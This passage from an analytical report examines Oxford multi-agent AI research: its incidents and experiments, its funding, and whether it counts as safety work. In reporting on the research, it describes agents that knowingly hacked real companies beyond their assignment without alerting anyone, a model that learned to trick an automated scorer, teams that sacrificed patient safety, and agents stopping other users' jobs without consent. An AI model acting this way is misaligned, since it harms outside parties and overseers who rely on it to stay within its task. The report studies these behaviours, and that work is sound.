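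It also comes close to the missing case study on emergent agency. METR found that the agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone. But the 2025 report describes groups whose members seem innocuous individually, and these agents did not, since many had started looking for ways to cheat before they found each other. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reported that agents often recognised that hacking real companies had nothing to do with their assignment, and that most carried on. Only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

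The incident is therefore poor evidence that *aligned* agents can cause a disaster together. An agent that knowingly exceeds its task needs fixing whether or not other agents are present, and the authors' own rule would exclude that part of the problem from their report. The presence of other agents did make some difference. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) describes agents that justified continuing on the grounds that their peers were doing it. It is much harder to say how many would have gone as far alone.

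One experiment in the security section looks better in hindsight. The experimenters fine-tuned a small model on documents that mentioned how to trick language models, then asked it to write film reviews that would score highly. It tried to trick the scorer in 4 per cent of cases when the scorer was presented as another model, and never when it was presented as a person. As with the ambulance, the experimenters had supplied the idea, but it turned out that agents could come to try to beat automated scorers without that help.

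### Teams that share a goal

A better test of the claim about alignment would give a common task to agents that behave well alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) did this with five of Anthropic's Claude models. In the main experiment, either one agent or a team of nine built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the team, one agent acted as project manager and split the job among eight programmer agents.

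The instructions set two goals that no program could meet together, so the agents had to decide which to give up. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. The test had 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Catching 95 per cent meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each, which averages $1,080 across all 100 patients before counting the cost of anyone else.

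Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent did. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and only about 1 point with the weaker Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview instead had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17.

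Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to discover that it would harm patients, and to fix it if they did. Controlling for those three behaviours removed 84 per cent of the gap. The explanation worked less well for the news task, where the same behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model.

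Hammond's team included something similar in 2025, but under ethics, where they were concerned with how to divide blame when several systems act together. This case fits awkwardly under miscoordination because the agents had the same instructions and worked together well enough to finish the program. None of them was assigned to check whether the result was safe.

This evidence also complicates the concession about capabilities. The gap showed no clear trend as models got stronger, and a group chat helped only some models on one of the tasks, which suggests that better reasoning and communication are not enough. The most reliable intervention was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone.

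The result is limited because all the models came from one company and the researchers treated the single agent's choice as the right one. The two goals were incompatible, so a team that chose differently had not necessarily made an error. But the instructions described a missed case as fatal, so it is hard to see the team's choice as just a different preference. Of the 2026 evidence, this result most closely matches the claim that alignment is not enough, although a fairly ordinary management practice fixed the problem.

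### One agent for each user

When the agents serve different people, the 2025 labels become harder to apply. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave several users a resource that couldn't satisfy all of them. Either one agent, the coordinator, served every user, or each user had a separate agent that could exchange messages with the others. The table gives average results, in per cent, for two Claude models in three of the four settings.

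| Setting | Measure | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | Value of finished work, compared with the best possible | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Programmers with a shared release deadline | Value of changes released, compared with the best possible | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Patients booking at a full clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

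In the fourth setting, where personal assistants arranged group orders and bookings, the coordinator met a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

Much of the loss came from agents that did too little, even though these are nominally mixed-motive settings, where failures should count as conflict. As teams grew from four members to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66 to 10 per cent. That is closer to the diffusion of responsibility in the sepsis teams than to conflict over resources. Some failures did look like conflict, such as in the computing task, where GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. But runs with such interference usually had higher total scores than runs without it.

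Communication didn't reliably help here either. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents that couldn't message each other succeeded 81 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for those that could, although they could still read shared patient notes. Clearer instructions helped much more. When Paliskara and colleagues told the agents to book urgent patients the same day, to act on information that came through another caller and to finish the booking before ending the call, the Opus 5 team's success rate rose to 95 per cent, above the coordinator's 84. In the computing task, adding a leader with instructions to put the most valuable work first helped teams of four and eight outperform the coordinator, but not teams of sixteen.

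## Who paid for the work, before and after 2020?

One simple explanation for the new safety language is that somebody paid for it. The main funders of the Oxford work are fairly easy to identify, because researchers usually thank their funders in their papers and universities often announce large awards. It is harder to find out how much each funder gave and what it wanted in return.

### The StarCraft money

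Samvelyan and colleagues thanked four public funders for supporting the 2019 StarCraft benchmark: the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme, the US National Institutes of Health, Innovation Fund Denmark, and Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). They also thanked four companies: DeepMind for funding a graduate scholarship, Oracle and NVIDIA for free cloud computing, and Microsoft for unspecified support.

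The list shows who funded the authors, not necessarily who wanted the benchmark. The medical research agency presumably had no interest in a StarCraft benchmark, and its grant probably supported one of the ten authors in other work. One of the EPSRC grants was joint with MURI, a US Department of Defense programme for university research, so the work had a defence connection well before anyone at Oxford wrote about multi-agent security. None of the eight funders exists mainly to support AI safety.

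Another project shows Microsoft's interest more clearly. Microsoft Research and Whiteson shared a postdoctoral researcher, Mingfei Sun, to develop reinforcement learning for video games. The project was to tackle credit assignment and exploration, both familiar from the StarCraft work. As a games company, Microsoft had commercial reasons to pay for solutions.

### A post in Foerster's new lab

The earliest known payment from a Cooperative AI funder to one of the Oxford labs was $200,000 from the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), for Schroeder de Witt to join the lab that Foerster was setting up. CAIF promised the money on its undated *Announcements* page, probably in about September 2021. On the same page, CAIF announced that its own donor would give $3 million to Carnegie Mellon University. *Polaris Ventures*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement,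 dates that gift to September 2021. Foerster arrived in Oxford the same autumn.

In its notice, CAIF described Schroeder de Witt's work as mainly deep multi-agent reinforcement learning and human-AI interaction, with some research on climate policy. It didn't mention security, attacks or hidden messages there, the subjects he later became known for.

This was a substantial grant by the standards of the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF). A 2025 CAIF list gives amounts for five recent awards, none of them to Oxford. The largest is $213,707, for a Harvard project on AI support for negotiators in humanitarian crises. Carnegie Mellon received far more in 2021, when CAIF gave $500,000 to the university's new Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab, led by Vincent Conitzer, on top of the donor's $3 million. The combined $3.5 million is more than seventeen times what Schroeder de Witt's post received, and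 it was for game theory rather than training agents.

### The donor behind the foundation

CAIF's initial $15 million came from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit founded in 2019. The center renamed itself Polaris Ventures in July 2022, when it had assets of about $200 million. It is now Macroscopic Ventures, according to the EA Forum's entry on the Cooperative AI Foundation.

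In a short statement on the early website of the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), the donor said it wanted to support research on "how to improve the quality of life of future generations" and endorsed CAIF's mission. The statement doesn't mention catastrophe or extinction.

The donor later described itself more specifically. *Macroscopic Ventures*, its page on the nonprofit jobs site Idealist, lists cooperative AI among its interests in artificial intelligence, along with governance, policy and welfare. The donor also works on animal welfare and on the dangers from fanatical ideologies and malevolent people, and it spends up to $100 million a year on grants and investments. The EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* presents cooperative AI as a way to reduce existential risks from conflict. According to that entry, the donor gave around $30 million in grants in 2025 and was an early investor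 in Anthropic.

The original funder of the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) has safety aims, in a broad sense that includes suffering as well as survival. It also has a say in how CAIF is run, since CAIF lists Jesse Clifton, a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic, among its trustees. Clifton co-led the conflict section of the 2025 report on multi-agent risks. Foerster, whose lab gained a researcher through CAIF's funding, is one of CAIF's advisers. Such overlaps are common in small fields, and there is no sign of anything improper. But when CAIF and the researchers it supports agree that a subject is important, their views shouldn't count as two independent opinions.

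### Schroeder de Witt's later funders

By February 2025 Schroeder de Witt had many more supporters. In the acknowledgements of the report on multi-agent risks, he thanked CAIF and five others:

- UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that includes EPSRC, for a Turing AI Fellowship grant;
- the UK government, for a grant whose number begins with "ICRF";
- armasuisse Science and Technology, the research arm of the Swiss defence procurement office;
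- OpenAI, for a "Superalignment Fast Grant";
- Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic organisation.

The Turing fellowship was probably a colleague's, since Schroeder de Witt's University of Oxford profile doesn't list it among the fellowships he holds. The letters ICRF match the UK Intelligence Community research fellowships, and he won one in 2024 for a project on detecting AI-generated media and hidden messages. These awards fund unclassified basic research that could help the intelligence, security and defence communities, according to the University of Oxford's *UK Intelligence Community Postdoc award will help researcher detect AI-generated media*. Each fellow gets at least two years of funding and an adviser from the intelligence community, according to Kellogg College's *Junior Research Fellow awarded prestigious grant with potential to advance national security*, which is about another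 Oxford winner.

Schroeder de Witt thanked OpenAI, the Foresight Institute, Schmidt Futures and CAIF in the first version of *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, in May 2025. He then won three fellowships in quick succession.

The first two came in the summer of 2025. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Research Fellowships 2025* describes a project to detect deepfakes, misleading uses of real material and concealed messages, with the larger aim of "founding a new discipline of multi-agent security". Schmidt Sciences chose him for its AI2050 programme, to study which threats from groups of agents are undetectable even in theory, and how to design systems that are safe despite them.

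The third award was the largest. The University of Oxford's *Two EPSRC Open Fellowships awarded to Oxford engineers* puts it at about £2.3 million, for a project called "Foundations of Systemic Alignment and Introspection for Trustworthy Multi-Agent AI". EPSRC, a public funder, had also helped to pay for the StarCraft benchmark. Six years later, it was funding one of the benchmark's authors for a project with "alignment" and "trustworthy" in its title.

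### How much of it was public money?

Going by the published amounts, taxpayers appear to have paid far more than philanthropists. EPSRC's £2.3 million is over fifteen times CAIF's $200,000 (about £150,000 in 2021). But this comparison leaves out every award of unknown size, including Schmidt's.

Schroeder de Witt's overall funding total gives a better estimate. His Oxford profile lists over £3.5 million as sole principal investigator. If that includes the EPSRC fellowship, about £1.2 million came from other funders. Some of that came from the Royal Academy and perhaps from the intelligence fellowship, so philanthropies and companies supplied at most about a third of the total. If the figure excludes the EPSRC fellowship, which had not yet begun, the full total is about £5.8 million, and philanthropies and companies supplied at most 60 per cent.

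Schmidt Sciences' profile of the University of Oxford researcher puts his total funding at over $4 million and lists UKRI first among the sources, ahead of the Royal Academy, Schmidt Futures, the Foresight Institute and Open Philanthropy. An earlier version of the profile put the total at over $2.2 million. Both versions call him a 2025 fellow, so a large part of the money seems to have arrived, or at least been added to the total, after he had made his name in multi-agent security.

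### Foerster's money

Foerster's largest known grant since he returned to Oxford has no stated safety purpose. In 2023 the European Research Council awarded him €2.3 million over five years for algorithms that help AI systems coordinate with people. The University of Oxford's *ERC Starter grant to fund development of foundational machine learning algorithms* presents the project as a continuation of his work on zero-shot coordination. It lists possible uses in traffic, warehouses and service jobs, and expresses the hope that AI will help workers instead of replacing them. The council's reviewers judge proposals only on scientific excellence, so Foerster did not need to present the project as protection against a catastrophe.

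His University of Oxford biography also mentions a JPMorgan award for work on AI in finance and an Amazon award for work on language models. On his own site, he lists a post as a research scientist at Meta's AI laboratory alongside his professorship.

In October 2022 he also won a grant from GoodAI, a company that wants to build general AI. According to GoodAI's *Scalable Environment for Artificial Intelligence and Cumulative Culture* (2022), he and his student Chris Lu planned a simulated world in which many simple agents might develop a culture, with each generation building on the skills of the last. GoodAI says it wants to speed up progress towards general AI "in a safe manner", but the project was about making agents more capable.

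Foerster therefore had plenty of money for multi-agent research that he didn't need to call safety work. This makes it less likely that he adopted safety language because he needed money, though it doesn't show what he would have done without CAIF.

### Students and the 2026 call

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) also supports doctoral students. Its *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* names two at Oxford, Julia Karbing and Sumeet Motwani, chosen from 177 applicants along with students at other universities. Schroeder de Witt and Torr supervise both. Karbing was already working on multi-agent security and deception, and Motwani had published research in 2024 on collusion between agents.

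The two Oxford fellows in the 2026 group, Shashank Reddy Chirra and Alistair Letcher, are Foerster's students. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, all fellows get yearly budgets for conferences and computing, and those who ranked in the top 1 per cent of the 240 applicants also get up to $40,000 a year towards living expenses for up to three years. The announcement doesn't list the fellows who receive the extra money.

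The fellowship doesn't seem to have determined what Chirra studied. Later in 2026, he led a study of coding agents as partners with a shared reward, a kind of work that CAIF's 2025 guidelines for research grants had put at a disadvantage.

A much larger source of money appeared in June 2026, when Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a call for proposals worth up to $10 million, together with Schmidt Sciences, CAIF and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, is supporting the call. DeepMind had earlier paid for a scholarship that supported work on the StarCraft benchmark, so it too has funded multi-agent research both before and after 2020.

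The Cooperative AI Foundation's funding call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, offers up to $300,000 for exploratory projects and up to $1 million for more ambitious ones. The organisers ask applicants to show why commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem they want to study. Companies can take part but can't lead a project.

The organisers expected to name the winners in autumn 2026. None had been announced on the Cooperative AI Foundation's blog by 9 September, and there is no known Oxford award from the call. Any award would come too late to explain why researchers at Oxford took up the subject. Oxford researchers had some influence on the call itself, since the organisers name the 2025 report on multi-agent risks, to which Foerster and Schroeder de Witt contributed, as one of three papers that inspired it.

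### Which came first?

A funder can start a change in research by getting researchers to take up a subject they would otherwise have left alone. It can also speed up a change already under way by paying for more people and time, or reward one by choosing researchers for what they have already done. If the safety work came before the grant, the grant can't have started it, although it may still have paid for much of what followed.

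The table sets the main awards against the recipients' earlier work on harm from AI agents. Amounts appear where they are known.

| Date | Funder | Recipient | Earlier work on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2019 | EU, US National Institutes of Health, EPSRC, Innovation Fund Denmark | StarCraft benchmark team | Foerster's 2017 warning about agents that don't learn reciprocity |
| By 2019 | DeepMind, Microsoft, Oracle, NVIDIA | StarCraft benchmark team | The same |
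| About September 2021 | CAIF, $200,000 | Schroeder de Witt | None mentioned in the announcement |
| October 2022 | GoodAI | Foerster | The 2017 warning; 2022 papers on deceptive attacks and hidden messages |
| 2023 | European Research Council, €2.3 million | Foerster | The same |
| 2024 | UK Intelligence Community fellowship | Schroeder de Witt | The 2022 papers; his 2022 warning about opponent shaping; the 2023 security workshop |
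| By February 2025 | UKRI, armasuisse, OpenAI, Schmidt Futures | Schroeder de Witt | Unclear, because the starting dates are unknown |
| January 2025 | CAIF fellowships | Karbing and Motwani | Motwani's 2024 research on collusion; Karbing's work on deception |
| Summer 2025 | Royal Academy of Engineering; Schmidt Sciences | Schroeder de Witt | All of the above, and his May 2025 survey of multi-agent security |
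| Later in 2025 | EPSRC, about £2.3 million | Schroeder de Witt | The same |
| February 2026 | CAIF fellowships | Chirra and Letcher | Not clear from the announcement |

The three fellowships of 2025 look like rewards for work Schroeder de Witt had already done. He had organised a workshop on multi-agent security two years earlier and had just published a survey of the field, and the Royal Academy adopted his name for it. He had also already published on hidden messages when he won the intelligence fellowship. But the fellowships also pay for years of further work, so they will speed up the change.

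CAIF's 2021 grant is the only award that could have paid for a change. It came before Schroeder de Witt's known safety work, and within about a year he was warning on CAIF's website that some learning agents were unsafe to deploy. When choosing projects to fund, CAIF also gives priority to improvements that would be unlikely without its support.

There are reasons to doubt that the grant alone changed Schroeder de Witt's direction. CAIF had announced support for research on multi-agent learning, and the main paper that followed, on model-free opponent shaping, was in that area. He then built a field around security, which CAIF hadn't mentioned in its notice. He had also been writing papers with Foerster for years, so he might well have joined the new lab with other funding. The grant most likely gave him time and an audience interested in what his results meant for safety. That would make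 it an early case of funding speeding up a change, although the evidence doesn't rule out a larger role.

The timing test has a more general weakness, because researchers know what funders want before they apply. CAIF's $15 million was public from May 2021, and other philanthropies were already paying for AI safety research. Someone who hoped for such a grant had a reason to publish on safety first, so the prospect of money could have influenced work that the table places before the grant.

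A better test would compare funded applicants with rejected ones. If the rejected applicants studied multi-agent safety anyway, the money probably mattered less than the subject's appeal. CAIF turned away more than 150 applicants for its 2025 fellowships alone, so the comparison is possible in principle, but CAIF doesn't seem to have published one.

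## How much of the groups' work is safety research?

Under a loose definition, almost any multi-agent paper counts as safety research, because an agent that fails in a game might also fail where the consequences are serious. Under a stricter test, a paper counts if it names a harm, measures something that bears on that harm, and would have no purpose if the harm were impossible. Harm here means damage to people or their interests outside the experiment, which excludes a low score in Hanabi.

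The third condition is the hardest to meet by rewording. Authors can mention a danger by adding one sentence to an introduction, but that doesn't change whether the work would be worth doing if AI could hurt nobody. A better card-playing AI would still be worth building, whereas a defence against hijacked agents would not.

### The test on five papers

*JaxMARL* (Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) presents a software library of multi-agent games and learning algorithms. It is easy to classify because its aim is to make experiments faster. Its co-authors included Foerster, Whiteson and Schroeder de Witt. Researchers usually run the game on an ordinary processor and the neural network on a graphics processor, so data has to move between the two. JaxMARL runs both on the graphics processor, with thousands of copies of the game at once.

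The original StarCraft battle with two Stalkers and three Zealots on each side runs at about 83 steps a second. JaxMARL's approximate version, which doesn't use the StarCraft II engine, runs at 540 steps a second with one copy and 2.7 million with 10,000 copies. In a simpler game, JaxMARL completed 1,024 separate QMIX training runs in 198 seconds, while the older PyMARL took 70 minutes to complete one.

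Rutherford and colleagues argue that this speed allows more careful science. They cite a review of 75 recent MARL papers, half of which tested methods in only one environment. Safety researchers can use the library too, because it includes grid worlds for studying opponent shaping. But the paper doesn't mention any harm, and researchers would want faster training just as much if AI were harmless.

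Other-play comes closer. Hu and colleagues list driving among its uses, alongside games and communication, and illustrate clashing conventions with the question "should we drive on the left or the right?" Such a clash could cause a crash, but the paper measures only points scored. The table applies the test to these two papers and three others. The last two are 2026 studies, one of coding agents by Chirra's team at FLAIR and one of agent security by Hagag's team, which included Schroeder de Witt of OWL.

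| Paper | Names a harm? | Measures something that bears on it? | Loses its point if the harm is impossible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMACv2, 2022 | No | No, it measures win rates | No |
| Other-play, 2020 | Only by implication | No, it measures game scores | No |
| JaxMARL, 2023 | No | No, it measures speed and game scores | No |
| Coding agents as partners (FLAIR), 2026 | Only in a warning not to assume the agents are safe | No, it measures game scores | No |
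| Architecture and security (OWL), 2026 | Yes, agents carrying out harmful requests | Yes, the share of harmful tasks completed | Yes |

The test classifies papers by their purpose, not by how useful they are for safety. A fast simulator might eventually do more for safety than a weak safety paper.

Some papers are also hard to classify. "Model-Free Opponent Shaping" (2022) doesn't count as safety research, because it treats exploiting other learners as a success. Schroeder de Witt's article on the same results does count, because he named extortion as the danger and reported an experiment on preventing it. The 2017 LOLA paper could be classified either way. It warns of disaster if agents don't learn reciprocity, and it measures reciprocity, but a selfish agent that earns more by shaping its opponent would interest game theorists regardless of safety.

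### A rough count of the publications

Foerster's publication list makes it possible to apply a cruder version of the test to more papers. dblp lists 91 preprints under his name from January 2021 to March 2025. Counting only preprints avoids double-counting papers that also appeared at conferences.

The papers are categorized by title. "Explicit" titles name an attack, a risk or AI safety itself. "Possible" titles concern problems that could be read as safety problems: coordination with people or unfamiliar partners, agents that cooperate with or influence each other, hidden messages, monitoring and alignment. *Off-Belief Learning* is also counted as "possible", although its subject isn't clear from its title.

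| Period | Preprints | Explicit | Possible | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2022 | 32 | 2 | 15 | 15 |
| 2023 | 12 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| January 2024 to March 2025 | 47 | 7 | 6 | 34 |
| Total | 91 | 9 | 22 | 60 |

About 10 per cent of the preprints are explicitly about safety or security. The share rises to about a third if every possible case is included, but that figure is generous, because the possible cases would include other-play, which fails the full test. Another reader might classify several titles differently. The list also only approximates FLAIR's output, because it covers one professor's papers, including some written mainly elsewhere.

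Titles explicitly about safety rose from 6 per cent of the preprints in 2021–2022 to 15 per cent in the latest period, but titles possibly about safety fell from 47 to 13 per cent. Together, the two categories shrank from just over half of the preprints to just over a quarter. Foerster's output grew mostly in areas other than coordination and safety, and a small amount of explicit safety work appeared, but his output as a whole did not shift from coordination to safety.

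Four of the seven recent papers with explicit titles are broad surveys or position papers with long author lists, and two of those are closely related papers on open-source AI. The other three are a defence against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), Rainbow Teaming, and AgentBreeder, which Foerster wrote with J. Rosser. AgentBreeder's subtitle, "Mitigating the AI Safety Impact of Multi-Agent Scaffolds", combines his earlier subject, multi-agent systems, with AI safety.

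Much of the rest is about making AI learn faster or better. It includes simulators such as Craftax and Kinetix, and programs that discover new learning algorithms. Two papers are about automated research. *The AI Scientist* is on "fully automated open-ended scientific discovery", and *MLGym* presents a test environment for AI research agents. Someone worried about rapid AI progress might even consider these harmful to safety.

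The same interest continued in *Check Your Work* (Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026), which Foerster co-authored. The paper uses checklists as feedback to improve language models on tasks whose answers, unlike those in mathematics and code, can't be strictly verified. Its stated aim is better performance, though better checking could also help people supervise AI.

Schroeder de Witt co-wrote 16 of the 91 preprints. Four of these are explicit (25 per cent), compared with five of the other 75 (7 per cent). That fits his later choice of field, but OWL's percentage can't be inferred from it, because all but one of the 16 appeared before 2025 and all are joint work with Foerster. OWL's share is probably much higher than FLAIR's, since the group exists to make AI systems secure. It won't be 100 per cent, because a paper on training several language models to reason better together would fail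 the test unless it also measured a danger.

### The same problem in different words

The wider set of descriptions makes it less likely that "safe" was added to Foerster's later biography for readers interested in governance.

| Source | Date | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 2020 | "the important problem of human-AI coordination" |
| University of Oxford, engineering department | Undated, after his arrival in autumn 2021 | "a crucial step towards human-AI coordination" |
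| Cashin-Garbutt, biography below the interview | January 2025 | "a crucial step towards safe human-AI coordination" |
| University of Oxford, AI governance initiative | Undated, 2023 or later | "a crucial step towards safe human-AI coordination" |

The January 2025 interview was for the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a neuroscience institute whose readers had no special interest in AI governance. Both versions of his biography with "safe" mention a 2023 grant that the department's page does not. The word therefore seems to have entered his standard biography after 2021, rather than being added for particular readers. Both later versions also describe his lab as developing "safe and scalable" machine learning methods.

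Other descriptions don't use the word "safety". Robohub's *Learning for Collaboration, Not Competition with Jakob Foerster* (2022) refers to "robust algorithms" for real-world applications. Foerster's own site lists "Principled Approaches to Human-AI Coordination" and "AI and Society" among his research interests, none of which mentions safety. The first interest listed is how AI might improve itself through computing power alone once human data runs out.

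### Three views of the danger

Foerster's views on AI risk centre on who controls the technology. He told Cashin-Garbutt that he was "not a big fan of the accumulation of power in closed-source AI companies". He said his lab would release everything it made, so that people working on cybersecurity could study it and prepare defences. He had returned to Meta part-time in September 2024 and hoped his team there would "leapfrog" the closed companies with new approaches to generalist intelligence.

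A month later he made a similar case on a podcast. According to the episode description in Metacast's *Prof. Jakob Foerster* (2025), he championed open-source AI as a route to responsible, decentralised development. The episode also covered democratic control of AI and compared swarms of agents with a single system. The description mentions two alignment topics as well, misaligned goals and Goodhart's law, which is the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

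Hammond is concerned about the AI systems themselves, and on the Future of Life Institute's page about him, he asks for "immediate and careful attention" to the existential risk they may pose. The research described there includes mathematical methods for checking what a group of self-interested agents will do, and mechanisms that help such agents commit to cooperating. Someone with his concern could see an open project to overtake the leading companies as another way of reaching dangerous systems sooner. Foerster could answer that such systems are more dangerous when a few private owners control them.

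Schroeder de Witt's published concerns are closer to those of a security engineer. He asks who could attack a network of agents, whether anyone would notice, and what evidence could show that the network is safe. Releasing a model openly can help because outsiders can inspect it and find its weaknesses, but it also lets attackers remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the model after release.

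The three men's collaborations overlap. Schroeder de Witt and Torr co-wrote the two 2024 papers on open-source generative AI with Foerster, and both titles include the phrase "risks and opportunities". Hammond and Foerster, with many others, co-wrote a 2024 survey on the alignment and safety of language models, a year before the report on multi-agent risks. They can agree on a list of problems while disagreeing about what would make the world safer.

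### The charge of safetywashing

Some of the sharpest criticism of loose safety labels came from inside the safety field. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024), written mostly by researchers at the Center for AI Safety, uses its title to mean presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. The paper does not discuss the Oxford groups, but its argument applies to any research that improves an AI capability and is presented as making AI safer.

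They tested the charge on benchmarks, in three steps. First, they collected the scores of 26 chat models on a set of ordinary capability tests, such as mathematics and reading. They put each test on the same scale and arranged the results in a matrix B, with a row for each model and a column for each test. Then they found the single direction, PC₁, along which the models differed most, and gave each model i a capability score:

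capability scoreᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This one number accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation between the chat models. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by their score on a safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation near 100 per cent means that the more capable model nearly always looks safer too, while one below zero means that more capable models tend to look less safe.

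| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81 |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people prefer | 79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Bias in decisions about people | 33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get round safeguards | −31 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −67 |
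| Biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88 |

For comparison, capability tests correlated with each other at 67.5 per cent on average. Around half the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability, so a company could raise its scores on them just by training a larger model.

A paper's choice of measure could matter more than its topic. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy, because its formula also rewards correct answers. A measure of only the gap between confidence and accuracy had a correlation of 20.1 per cent. Two papers on calibration could therefore report very different kinds of progress.

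Ren and colleagues suggest three reasons for safetywashing. Companies want good publicity, researchers want grants, and work by a known safety team can pass as safety research even when it is "one reframing and a new author list away" from looking like an ordinary capabilities paper. The third reason, "safety by association", is the most relevant to Oxford because the StarCraft and Hanabi research could have acquired a safety label in much the same way, through a new funder, workshop or report.

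The charge of mislabelling doesn't apply to most of FLAIR's work, because nobody called that work safety research. Rutherford and colleagues, for example, presented their simulator only as a fast simulator. The charge is stronger against the word "safe" in Foerster's biography and the inclusion of credit assignment in the 2025 list of multi-agent risks.

The study has limits. It covers only models from 2024 and earlier, such as Llama 2 and Llama 3. Newer models also tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so a correlation between capability and safety doesn't show that one produced the other. A rank correlation also ignores the size of the differences between models. If ten models scored between 50 and 53 on a safety benchmark, in exact order of capability, the correlation would be 100 per cent, even though the most capable model scored only three points higher than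 the least capable. A good safety method might raise a model's score by thirty points.

In the online discussion *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a commenter replying on behalf of the researchers accepted this last point. The commenter agreed that a benchmark on which scores vary little is less open to safetywashing, even if the correlation is high, and said the researchers should probably have stated this explicitly. The original paper had touched on the issue by treating a steep slope, as well as a high correlation, as a warning sign.

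### When one result serves both ends

The best defence of the Oxford work is that one result can improve both capability and safety. A driverless car that coordinates well with strangers gets its passengers home sooner and hits fewer people. Ren and colleagues accept that the two are intertwined, but they think safety research should improve safety more than it improves capability.

Suppose 1,000 cars an hour pass through a junction, with 10 near-collisions. A new coordination method lets 1,200 through, with 12 near-collisions. The near-collision rate is still 1 per cent, so each journey is as risky as before. If there were only 6 near-collisions among the 1,200 cars, the rate would halve and the defence would succeed. The number of cars alone wouldn't distinguish these outcomes, and a Hanabi score alone likewise doesn't show whether a method reduces risk.

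Even the second result might be a weak reason to prefer this research to work on problems that better general models won't solve. If next year's cars achieved the same result without the method, because better general models had learned to coordinate, the research would have brought the benefit forward by a year, though that could still save lives.

The study by Chirra's team gives some early evidence that zero-shot coordination behaves somewhat like a capability, since stronger language models coordinated better with strangers. However, asking for the best self-play score brought back the old problem of private conventions. Stronger models therefore help if developers ask for coordination with strangers, and research that taught developers to ask for it would have contributed to safety even if the improvement itself came from stronger models.

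Conflict and collusion are better candidates by this standard, because greater capability may make them worse. Hagag's team came closest to the right kind of experiment, because they measured harmful and harmless tasks separately. The large differences between models are harder to interpret, because better safety training, greater capability or both could explain why GPT-5.4 refused more than GPT-4o. Comparing versions of one model that differed only in their safety training would help separate the two explanations.

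Research on zero-shot coordination lacks an experiment that measures safety. Researchers could put independently trained agents in a task where mistakes injure simulated bystanders, and report injuries and task performance separately. They would compare other-play or off-belief learning with a newer general model that had no special coordination training. If the older methods still prevented more injuries at the same level of performance, the researchers would have a measured basis for the phrase "safe human-AI coordination."
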